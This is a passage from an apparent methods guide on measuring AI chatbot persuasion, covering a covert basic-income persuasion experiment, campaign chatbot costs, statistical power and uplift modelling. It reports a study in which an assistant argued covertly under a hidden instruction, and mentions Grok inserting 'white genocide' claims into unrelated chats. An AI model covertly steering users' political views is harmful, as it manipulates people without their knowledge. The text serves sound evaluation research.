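
Like predicted ghost ads, this replay simulates the treatment for people in every group, so its predictions are comparable across groups, but they are much less exact. A predicted ghost ad concerns one space on one page at one moment, and in the retargeting campaign 99.9% of treated users with a prediction saw the advertisement. The replay had to use one month of conversations to forecast the next two. The third of participants with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the lowest still had 0.78, so the researchers could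 not drop the lowest third as unexposed.

They used the predictions to test whether people with more opportunities to be persuaded changed their views more, and found no evidence that they did. But the test was too imprecise to show that extra conversations make no difference. If the effect were strictly proportional to the number of persuasive conversations, it would be about 0.02 standard deviations in the lowest third and 0.05 in the highest, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect.

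A closer equivalent of predicted ghost ads would run during the experiment. Whenever a user in any group sent a message, the system would generate a hidden second reply under the persuasive instruction and log the message if that reply argued about basic income. The analyst would then compare only people with a logged message, starting from each person's first. If about half the participants had one, as the exposure figures suggest, the margin of error on the effect among exposed people would fall from about 0.07 to 0.05. Evaluators could also run the log without showing anyone a persuasive reply, to estimate how often a model with such an instruction would argue about the topic.

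### How ordinary the use was

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Basic income is a low-salience issue that few people think about much, so firm views on it are less common. The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and steered them towards economic subjects. Velez and colleagues expect the effect would be smaller on a more polarised issue.

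Other features of the study probably reduced the effect. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company could. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand and knew that they might encounter persuasive content.

Velez and colleagues argue that a company seeking a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, which would make the effort easier for users and outside auditors to detect. Their data support the claim about users, since participants were far more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them in the open conversation than during the eight covert weeks.

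The participants were also more politically engaged than voters in general and more often Democrats. The researchers invited 4.97 million voters, and 3,160 people ended up in the experiment.

### What it costs to start a conversation

A political campaign has no assistant of its own and must pay to reach people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, include this cost by following the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. For a campaign chatbot,

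people persuaded = people reached × share who have the conversation × effect of the conversation.

They estimated the last term in a survey experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, each effect was about 5 points. A second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements on three issues and found no advantage for the chatbot.

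To estimate the share who have the conversation, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. When they offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages, or 0.88%. If a campaign could show this advertisement to 130 million American adults, about half the total, it would persuade

130 million × 0.88% × 5% ≈ 57,000 people.

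That is only 0.044 percentage points per person reached, although each conversation is worth 5 points.

Chen and colleagues then compared the costs of several ways of reaching people.

| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement, no chatbot | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
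| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives a nearly identical range of $48 to $75. The survey site is the cheapest option, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade about 5,500 people.

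The chatbot's cost advantage depends on assuming that its whole effect would persist in the real world but only 1% of an advertisement's would, an imbalance that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts they asked to estimate how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would persist. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot routes. The chatbot's effect probably shrinks in the real world too, because the transcripts suggested that people from the survey site were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta.

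Newer models have improved the acceptance step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Doubling the effect of a conversation would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but it would not raise the share of people who start a conversation, which is 0.88%.

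### The missing evidence of persuasion in the wild

Commentators disagree about how much the laboratory results matter when so few people start such conversations. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) replies that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli argues that strong effects have not appeared outside studies, and offers several kinds of evidence from politics.

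In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing toward the Republicans. The result is weak evidence about chatbots, because people don't converse with an advertisement and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

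Some campaigns did use chatbots, to send text messages to voters. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Suppose that every one of those exchanges had worked as well as the open conversation about basic income, which moved support for a monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Opinion among the targeted voters would have shifted by

1.7% × 21 ≈ 0.36 points,

which nobody could detect next to a four-point polling error. The missing swing is therefore compatible with very persuasive conversations, as long as few people have them.

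Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that had used its models. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one would presumably be harder to catch. It also dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, concludes that AI systems probably do not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but stresses that this is hard to know. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships and changing what whole groups believe, and neither a ten-minute trial nor an election result measures these well.

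The argument about attention applies best to campaigns and foreign governments, which have to attract people to each conversation. A company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention and needs only a conversation where politics is relevant. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Even these small shares could amount to many conversations for a widely used assistant. A company could also bring up politics in unrelated conversations, but people might notice. In May 2025, news outlets reported that xAI's chatbot Grok was inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about baseball and sinus treatments.

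Simon and Tadepalli are probably right that persuasion is currently limited by exposure. The experiment on basic income shows that attention alone is not enough, because even people who encountered the covert argument changed their views much less than those who had a full conversation about it.

### When an algorithm picks the audience

Developers may also want to compare the influence of two models on live traffic. Advertisers have had trouble making the same kind of comparison between two advertisements, because a platform that optimizes for clicks shows them to different people, even when the advertiser has chosen identical settings. The marketing scholars Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz call this divergent delivery. As a result, a difference in sales reflects both the advertisements and the audiences.

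Johnson and colleagues describe a partial fix, in which Google has the system that chooses viewers treat two advertisements as one. The audiences then match, but they contain everyone who seems likely to click on either advertisement. The shoe company learns how its advertisement affects a mixture of shoe lovers and turtle lovers, rather than the people it would normally reach.

Chatbot services also sort people, because users choose between models and some services automatically send harder questions to a larger one. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants could switch to the more advanced model, but only 28% did so during the treatment period. A comparison of the people who talked to each model would therefore also reflect differences between the users.

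Randomly assigning users to models solves this only if the analyst keeps every assigned user in the comparison, because each model affects which users discuss a subject with it. For example, model A might discuss the petition only with users who bring it up, while model B raises it with anyone who mentions local news.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned to the model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
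| Users who discuss the petition with it | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share of these who would sign anyway | 30% | 12% |
| Share of these who sign after the conversation | 32% | 14% |
| Extra signatures | 10 | 40 |

A conversation about the petition raises the signing rate by 2 percentage points with either model, but model B produces four times as many extra signatures because it has four times as many of these conversations. Comparing only the people who discussed the petition makes model A look far more persuasive, since 32% of them sign with A and only 14% with B. Comparing all the users assigned to each model avoids this mistake, although detecting a difference of 30 signatures would take a much larger trial.

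To find out which model is more persuasive per conversation, an evaluator can wait until a user brings up the petition and then randomly choose which model replies. Both models then talk to the same kinds of people about the same subject. This method doesn't measure how often each model would have raised the petition unprompted, so a developer also needs the comparison of all users assigned to each model to measure total influence.

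## How many participants a trial needs

The smaller an effect is, the more people a trial needs to tell it apart from chance. Evaluators usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

### The basic rule

Suppose each arm has n people and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two arms' means then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

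SE = √(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ√(2/n).

To be significant, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them are no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors for the trial to have 80% power. If d is the effect in standard deviations of the outcome,

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d² per arm.

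Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, recommended that statisticians in drug research memorise this rule, and online experimenters now use it too. For 90% power, the 16 in the formula becomes 21.

Detecting the effect of the open conversation about basic income (0.36 standard deviations) takes 16 ÷ 0.36², or about 125 people per arm. Detecting the effect of the covert persuasion (0.034) takes about 14,000.

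For a yes/no outcome, σ² is q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two arms' rates. Detecting a rise in petition signatures from 12% to 18% takes 16 × 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 0.06², or about 570 people per arm. Detecting a rise from 12% to 14% takes about 4,500 per arm.

The sample size in these formulas is the number of people, not conversations. The covert group in the basic income experiment had 92,308 conversations but only 1,422 people, and one person's conversations resemble each other. In an example from *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023), the calculated sample is 1,440 visits per arm if each visit to a website is treated as independent, but nearly 4,000 after allowing for repeat visits by the same users.

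### Why advertisers need millions of people

*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online advertising experiments by large US retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached hundreds of thousands of people or more.

In Lewis and Rao's typical retail campaign, the advertiser spent 14 cents per person. Sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. At a profit margin of 50%, the campaign had to add 35 cents of sales per person to earn a 25% return. That is an effect of 0.35 ÷ 75, or 0.0047 standard deviations, so the rule gives about 735,000 people per arm. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would miss this return 74% of the time.

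That calculation only concerns whether the advertisements had any effect. The median standard error for the return on investment was 26 percentage points, which makes the 95% interval about 100 points wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 25% could have lost a quarter of the money or made a 75% profit. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), concludes that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

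Opinions on a five-point scale vary much less than spending, so persuasion trials can be far smaller than advertising trials. But as in advertising, an effect that is hard to detect can still matter. A tiny effect can cover an ad's low cost per person, and a tiny effect from a widely used chatbot can add up across its users. If the chatbot raised signing from 12% to 12.1% among 10 million users, it would add 10,000 signatures, but detecting that rise would take about 1.7 million people per arm.

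### When only some people are exposed

If only a share p of the treated group encounters the argument, the effect of assignment shrinks from d to p × d. The required sample therefore grows by a factor of 1/p², to 16 ÷ (p × d)². The World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* gives the multipliers for programmes that people can decline: 4 if half take part, 16 if a quarter do and 400 if one in twenty does. If some of the control group are exposed too, p is the difference in exposure between the groups. In the basic income experiment that difference was 51 percentage points, so incomplete exposure multiplied the required sample by almost four.

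Logging which control users would have been exposed, as advertisers do with ghost ads, reduces the multiplier from 1/p² to 1/p. The analyst then needs only n people per arm who were or would have been exposed, and finding them takes n/p users per arm. At 5% exposure, that is 20n users per arm instead of 400n.

The 1/p² rule assumes that the people who are exposed respond like everyone else. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* considers what happens if the people who would benefit most are the most likely to take part. In its example, cutting participation from 100% to 50% lowers power from 99.7% to 65% under the rule, but only to 90% if the half who take part are those who would benefit most. The opposite may be true of political persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most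 engaged, and that such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. If so, a trial needs even more participants than the rule implies.

### Asking the question beforehand

Much of the variation in people's answers comes from opinions they already held. If a trial asks the same question before treatment, the analyst can predict each person's final answer from the first one and compare only what is left over. When the two answers have a correlation of r, the leftover variance is

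σ² × (1 − r²),

so the required sample shrinks by the same factor. Online experimenters call a version of this method CUPED, and *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the formula. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the sample, and one of 0.9 saves about four fifths. Because the baseline answer predates random assignment, the adjustment doesn't bias the estimate.

The basic income experiment shows how much this can help. It compared 1,154 people in the covert group with 1,412 others. Without adjustment, the standard error would be about

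√(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) ≈ 0.04 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues' earlier test, about social media, had 2,550 people and a standard error of 0.043 without adjustment, close to the calculated 0.04. In the basic income test, they adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's attitude, among other things, and the standard error fell to 0.018. Since (0.018 ÷ 0.04)² is about 0.2, the earlier measures together had a correlation of about 0.9 with the final answer. An unadjusted trial would have needed about 12,500 people for the same precision.

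Even so, the trial was small for the effect it found. With 2,566 people, it had 80% power only for effects of at least 2.8 × 0.018, or 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.034 with the same power would require about 2,800 people per arm, after adjustment.

The next table combines the two factors in one formula, n ≈ 16 × (1 − r²) ÷ (p² × d²), where d is the effect on people who are exposed.

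| Effect if exposed | Share exposed | People per arm, no baseline | People per arm, baseline with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 100% | 125 | 25 |
| 0.36 | 50% | 500 | 95 |
| 0.36 | 5% | 49,000 | 9,400 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1,600 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 6,400 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 640,000 | 122,000 |

Adjusting for baseline data improves precision less when the outcome is an action than when it is an attitude. In *When Less Is More*, Johnson, Lewis and Reiley (2017) had two years of purchase history for 3 million people in an advertising experiment, yet adjusting for it and other data improved precision by only 5%. Removing sales that the advertisements could not have affected improved it by 31%. A one-off decision, such as signing a particular petition, cannot be measured beforehand, so an evaluator who chooses a real action as the outcome should plan for nearly as many participants as a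 trial without adjustment would need.

### Comparing subgroups

An evaluator may also want to know whether a chatbot persuades one kind of person more than another. Suppose a trial splits N people evenly between two arms, and half the people in each arm are under 40. The overall effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The effect within one age group is estimated from half as many people, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Subtracting one group's effect from the other's combines two equally uncertain estimates, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The difference between the groups therefore has a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice that of the overall effect.

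The number of extra participants this requires depends on the size of the difference. The table uses the petition trial, whose average effect is 6 points.

| Effect in one half | Effect in the other half | Difference | Sample compared with the overall effect | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 0 points | 12 points | the same | 570 |
| 9 points | 3 points | 6 points | 4 times | 2,300 |
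| 7.5 points | 4.5 points | 3 points | 16 times | 9,100 |

The statistician Andrew Gelman made the last row's multiplier well known in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). A trial with 80% power for the overall effect has only 10% power for a difference between groups that is half as large. The few estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true difference, because only a large overestimate can reach significance. Gelman regards half the overall effect as a reasonable default size for a difference, but acknowledges in a follow-up post (2023) that some treatments work on one group and not at all on another.

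A common shortcut is to test each group separately and report a difference if one result is significant and the other isn't. The blog Data Colada lists this as one reason so many small studies seem to find such differences. Suppose the effect is 5 points among women and 3 among men, each with a standard error of 2. Only the effect among women is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is not significant.

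In the basic income experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among those who did not. This gap is larger than the overall effect, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would require roughly ten times as many participants.

An effect on a group that makes up 1% of the sample is even harder to detect. In a trial of 2,566 people, the group has about 26 members, or 13 per arm. Without adjustment, the standard error of the effect on this group is about 0.4 standard deviations, ten times that for the whole sample. About half the time, the trial would fail to detect an effect on the group twice as large as that of the open conversation.

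To detect an effect of 0.36 within this group, an evaluator needs 125 of its members in each arm, and therefore about 25,000 participants. Showing that the group's effect is 0.36 larger than everyone else's requires about as many participants, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group.

The overall effect is also too small to serve as a warning. If the 1% move by a full standard deviation and nobody else moves, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 160,000 people per arm. Recruiting the group directly takes far fewer people. For an effect of one standard deviation, the rule gives 16 members per arm, and an evaluator could find these 32 people by giving about 3,200 people a screening questionnaire. But this only works if the evaluator already knows which characteristic to screen for.

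### What a null result rules out

A statistically insignificant result does not show that a chatbot has no effect, a warning Barajas and colleagues also give advertisers. The upper end of the confidence interval is more useful, because it is the largest effect reasonably consistent with the data. An evaluator can compare it with a threshold of concern, the smallest effect that would justify action. The examples below use a threshold of 2 percentage points.

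| Estimate | 95% interval | Significantly above zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −0.5 to 1.5 | no | below the threshold |
| 0.5 points | −3 to 4 | no | inconclusive |
| 1 point | 0.4 to 1.6 | yes | real, but below the threshold |
| 4 points | 2.5 to 5.5 | yes | above the threshold |

The upper limit for the effect of the covert persuasion about basic income on the yes/no question was 3.7 points, which rules out a shift of 5 points but not one of 2. Velez and colleagues also asked one question about basic income in seven weekly surveys and found no significant effect in any of them. The highest weekly estimate was 0.023 standard deviations, with an upper limit of about 0.06, so the weekly results are compatible with the effect of 0.034 in the final survey.

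The same analysis applies to Google DeepMind's finding of no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor. If the study divided its 610 participants equally among the two models and the flashcards, it had at least 80% power only for differences of about 14 percentage points or more on a yes/no outcome with a rate near 50%.

The evaluator has to set the threshold before seeing the data, because otherwise a developer could choose a number just above the upper limit. The evaluator can calculate the threshold from the total harm that would be unacceptable. If a developer considers 10,000 unwanted signatures unacceptable and expects a million such conversations, the threshold is 1 percentage point.

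The threshold also determines the sample size. If the true effect is zero, a threshold T must be at least 2.8 standard errors for the upper limit to fall below it in 80% of trials. This is the basic rule with T in place of the expected effect. Ruling out a rise of 2 points from a baseline of 12% therefore takes about 4,200 people per arm. If the true effect is 1 point, the gap to the threshold is half as wide and the trial needs four times as many people.

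### Fixing the analysis in advance

A trial with several outcomes, subgroups and controls offers many chances to find a significant result. Preregistration limits this by putting the planned analysis in a dated public record. Velez and colleagues registered theirs after assigning people to groups but before collecting any outcome data. They specified a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the direction the chatbot argued, and the covert effect was significant (p = 0.025). A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, on the border of significance, so it matters that they chose the test beforehand.

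They also list six departures from the plan. For example, the plan did not specify how to turn the five-point answers into yes or no, so the estimates of 1 and 21 percentage points depend on a later decision to count neutral answers as opposition. The researchers also cancelled a second follow-up because the first covert effect was so small, so they did not measure how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted. Neither change affected the main comparison in standard deviations.

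Preregistration doesn't remove the problem of running many tests. The experiment had 17 planned subgroups. If the chatbot had affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would have been 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%.

The **Holm correction** keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Velez and colleagues applied it to nine ratings of the assistant. The finding that users noticed an attempt to persuade them had a p-value of about 0.005 before correction and 0.049 after.

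**False discovery rate** corrections are more lenient. They limit the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, and the researchers used one for the 17 subgroups. This suits a search for groups to study further, where a few false leads are tolerable. The stricter correction is better for supporting a claim that a model is safe to release or that it manipulates a particular group.

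Correcting for multiple outcomes also increases the number of participants needed. With five equally important outcomes, the smallest p-value has to be below 1%. Lehr gives a constant of 23.5 instead of 16 for that level, which means nearly 50% more participants. An evaluator can avoid this increase by naming one main outcome and treating the others as exploratory.

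## Estimating which people are moved

The simplest way to find out who is moved is to test a comparison named before the trial, such as the one between past signers and everyone else in the petition example. A regression with an interaction term does this:

Y = a + bW + cS + dWS + error.

W is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation, and S is 1 for past signers. The coefficient b is the uplift among people who are not past signers, and d is the uplift among past signers minus b. In the example, b is 7.7 points and d is −5.7 points. The interval for d runs from about −14 to 2, which includes zero.

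This test assumes little beyond random assignment, but it only covers characteristics chosen beforehand. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, point out that fixing subgroups in advance makes it hard to discover strong but unexpected differences.

Uplift models search for such differences across many characteristics at once. The evaluator then has to show that the differences are real by testing them on people whose data was not used to fit the model.

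### Models built on two predictions

The simplest uplift model combines two outcome models, one fitted to the treated group and one to the control group. The analyst uses both to predict a person's chance of signing, then subtracts the control model's prediction from the treatment model's. Marketers have done this with pairs of logistic regressions, and *Uplift Regression* (2019) describes software that does the same. Statisticians call this method the T-learner, where T stands for "two".

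Both models can predict outcomes well even when the difference between their predictions is badly wrong. For example, a chatbot might raise the signing rate by 6 points for everyone, from 30% to 36% among past signers and from 4% to 10% among other people. If the control group is large, its model will predict different rates for past signers and other people. If the treated group is small, its model may leave out past signing and predict 18% for everyone. Subtracting the control predictions from the treated ones then gives an uplift of −12 points for past signers and 14 points for other people, which wrongly suggests that the chatbot puts off the first group and is especially persuasive to the second. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) shows that simplifying the two models separately can make estimated effects vary between people in this way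 even when the true effect is zero for everyone.

An alternative, the S-learner ("single"), fits one model to everybody, with treatment as one more characteristic, and predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment. It tends to err in the other direction. If treatment predicts signing only weakly compared with past behaviour, the fitted model may leave treatment out and so predict zero uplift for everyone.

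Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, proposed the X-learner, which repairs the two-model method in four steps:

1. Fit the two outcome models as before.
2. For each treated person, subtract the control model's prediction from the actual outcome. A past signer with a predicted 30% chance of signing without the conversation scores 0.7 if they sign and −0.3 if they don't. For each control person, subtract the actual outcome from the treated model's prediction.
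3. Fit one model that predicts the treated group's scores from their characteristics, and another that does the same for the control group's scores.
4. Average the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the one that relies on the larger group's outcome model.

In the example, the treated past signers' scores average 0.36 × 0.7 − 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.06, which is the correct uplift. The poor outcome model for the small treated group now has little influence.

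The X-learner works best when one group is much larger than the other, or when uplift follows a simpler pattern than the outcome. If most people's uplift is zero, the single model usually does better. No method was best in all the simulations by Künzel and colleagues.

They also applied the X-learner to a field experiment on voter turnout in Michigan. Researchers had assigned 38,218 registered voters to receive a mailer that threatened to tell their neighbours whether they voted, and 191,243 to receive nothing. The mailer raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. The predicted uplift was highest among people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. A few who had voted in only one showed signs of backlash. The original researchers had found no such variation with simple linear models.

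### Rewriting the outcome

Another approach changes the outcome so that any ordinary prediction method will estimate uplift. In a 50:50 trial, the transformed outcome is

Z = 2Y for treated people, and Z = −2Y for the control group.

Among people with characteristics x, half are treated on average, so the mean of Z is

½ × 2E[Y(1) | X = x] − ½ × 2E[Y(0) | X = x] = τ(x).

In the petition trial, each of the 180 treated signers gets a 2, each of the 120 control signers gets a −2, and everyone else gets 0. The mean is (360 − 240)/2,000 = 0.06, the same 6 points as before. If the chance of treatment is e instead of one half, the formula becomes Z = Y(W − e)/(e(1 − e)).

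The method needs only random assignment with known probabilities, but its estimates can be very noisy. On a 0–100 attitude scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, most people's Z is a large positive or negative number. An average effect calculated from Z has about five times the variance of a simple comparison between the groups. The method performed poorly in simulations by Künzel and colleagues. Subtracting each person's pre-treatment answer from their final one before doubling removes much of the noise.

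The R-learner, which Nie and Wager introduced, develops this idea further:

1. Predict each person's outcome from their characteristics, ignoring which group they were in. Call this prediction m(X), and make it with a model fitted to other people's data (cross-fitting).
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual outcome.
3. Find the function τ that minimizes the sum over all participants of [(Y − m(X)) − (W − 0.5)τ(X)]².

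Past signers in the example sign 36% of the time after the conversation and 30% without it, so m is 33%. On average, treated past signers are 3 points above this prediction and control ones are 3 points below. W − 0.5 is +½ for treated people and −½ for controls, so multiplying it by an uplift of 6 points gives both differences.

Nie and Wager proved, for one family of models, that moderate errors in the first step hardly affect the accuracy of the last step. The last step can still be inaccurate if its model is too simple to capture the true pattern or too flexible for the sample size. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) compares 12 uplift methods and cautions that samples in the hundreds may put methods with several fitted steps, such as this one, at a disadvantage.

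### Trees, forests and honest splitting

An uplift tree divides people with a series of questions, choosing each one to separate people whose uplift differs. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, score a possible split as

share in group 1 × share in group 2 × (difference in estimated uplift)².

In the petition trial, past signing splits people 30:70 into groups whose uplifts differ by 5.7 points, which scores 0.3 × 0.7 × 5.7² ≈ 6.8. If a split on age gave two equal groups with uplifts of 8 and 4 points, it would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4. The algorithm therefore splits on past signing first, then repeats the search within each group. The predicted uplift for everyone in a final group, or leaf, is the leaf's treated rate minus its control rate.

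A tree works well if people in the same leaf have similar uplifts. The main danger is that the search for splits can pick a difference that arose by chance. Suppose the uplift is 6 points for everybody, and the evaluator has recorded 20 irrelevant yes/no characteristics that each divide the 2,000 participants in half. The largest apparent difference will typically be about 7 points, such as 9.5 in one half and 2.5 in the other, and the algorithm will choose that split.

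*Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015) introduced *honest* splitting, which uses one part of the sample to form the groups and another to estimate their effects. The split in the example would still be useless, but both groups' estimates from the second part would average 6 points, so the tree would no longer exaggerate the difference.

A causal forest averages many honest trees, each grown on a random subsample. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist, 2026) describes the widely used version. The software counts how often each participant lands in the same leaf as the person of interest, then compares treated and control participants, giving more weight to those who share that person's leaf more often.

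Wager and Athey proved that a causal forest's estimates approach the true conditional effects as the sample grows, and that analysts can put confidence intervals around them. The proof assumes that outcomes change smoothly with people's characteristics and that every kind of person has some chance of being in either group. The result is less reassuring for a trial with a few thousand people and many characteristics, because a person's nearest matches may not be very similar to them.

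Honest splitting also leaves less data for each part of the procedure. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, Hou and Fernández-Loría found that honest forests could need up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of forests that used all the data for both parts. The disadvantage was greatest when effects varied a lot and the sample was large enough to detect that variation. They recommend choosing whichever version predicts conditional effects better. An evaluator who wants to publish the effect in a subgroup identified with a tree should still estimate it with fresh data.

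### Checking a model when nobody sees individual uplift

Because nobody observes an individual's uplift, the evaluator has to check an uplift model's predictions on groups:

1. Set aside a random part of the sample before fitting anything.
2. Fit the model to the rest, and use it to predict the uplift of each held-out person.
3. Sort the held-out people from highest to lowest predicted uplift and divide them into groups.
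4. In each group, subtract the control group's rate from the treated group's rate.

The predictions use only characteristics people had before the coin flip, so each group is a small randomized experiment. The table shows 1,000 held-out people in five groups of 200, each with 100 treated and 100 control members.

| Group | Mean predicted uplift | Treated who sign | Control who sign | Observed uplift | Running total of extra signatures | Running total if sorted at random |
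|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 16 points | 30 | 16 | 14 points | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 points | 22 | 13 | 9 points | 23 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 points | 17 | 12 | 5 points | 28 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 points | 12 | 9 | 3 points | 31 | 24 |
| 5 (lowest) | −4 points | 9 | 10 | −1 point | 30 | 30 |

**The Qini curve** plots the running total of extra signatures against the share of people included so far. A useless model would produce roughly the straight line in the last column. The curve here rises above that line, peaks at 31 after four groups, and drops to 30 when it includes the last group, whose observed uplift is negative. The gaps between curve and line are 8, 11, 10, 7 and finally 0, so the area between them is

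0.2 × (8 + 11 + 10 + 7) = 7.2 signatures.

Dividing 7.2 by the 500 treated people gives a Qini coefficient of 0.0144. Software packages scale this number differently, so only coefficients from the same package can safely be compared. The interval around the 7.2 is roughly 1 to 13, which suggests that the ranking is better than random. The results for the separate groups are much weaker evidence. The top group's estimate is 14 points, plus or minus about 12, and the bottom group's is −1, plus or minus 8, so the table provides no evidence of backlash.

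**Rank-weighted average effects** are a family of measures that includes the Qini coefficient. In *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) first subtract the average effect from the uplift among the top-ranked share u of people. In the table, this gives 14 − 6 = 8 points for the top fifth, 5.5 for the top two fifths, then 3.3, 1.8 and 0. The plain average of these five numbers, about 3.7 points, approximates the measure called AUTOC. Weighting each number by u before averaging gives the Qini coefficient.

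The AUTOC puts the most weight on people at the very top of the ranking, so it has more statistical power than the Qini coefficient when only a small group responds, and less when a large part of the population does. A researcher looking for a few highly susceptible people should therefore choose the AUTOC, and should do so before seeing the results.

**Calibration tests** check whether the predictions are the right size as well as in the right order. In the table, predicted uplift ranges over 20 points and observed uplift over 15. A line fitted through the five pairs has a slope of 0.75, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.4. A slope of 1 would mean that predicted differences match observed ones, and a slope of 0 that the predictions carry no information. The interval excludes 0 but includes 1, so the model has probably found real differences, but we can't tell from these data whether it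 exaggerates them.

Ranking measures can't detect errors in the size of predicted uplift. Adding 10 points to every prediction would leave the Qini curve unchanged, although the model would now predict a positive uplift for everyone. This mattered in Li's analysis of data from a job-training experiment, where the task was to treat everyone with a predicted uplift above zero. Choosing a model by its Qini coefficient worked no better than choosing one at random, but adjusting the cut-off removed 81% of the resulting loss. The evidence is modest because it comes from repeated splits of one small sample. Still, an evaluator who wants to claim that no group's uplift exceeds a threshold needs calibrated predictions.

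Li also tested the Qini coefficient on simulated outcomes, where the true effects are known. On a standard benchmark with a continuous outcome, models with better Qini coefficients were hardly more accurate (a mean rank correlation of 0.07). The area under the uplift curve tracked accuracy much better (0.56). It uses the difference in mean outcomes at each point of the ranking instead of a running total. The Qini coefficient worked normally on two other sets of continuous data, and Li could not explain why it failed on the first. For attitudes on a 0–100 scale, it makes sense to report both measures and be wary of a model that ranks best on only one of them.

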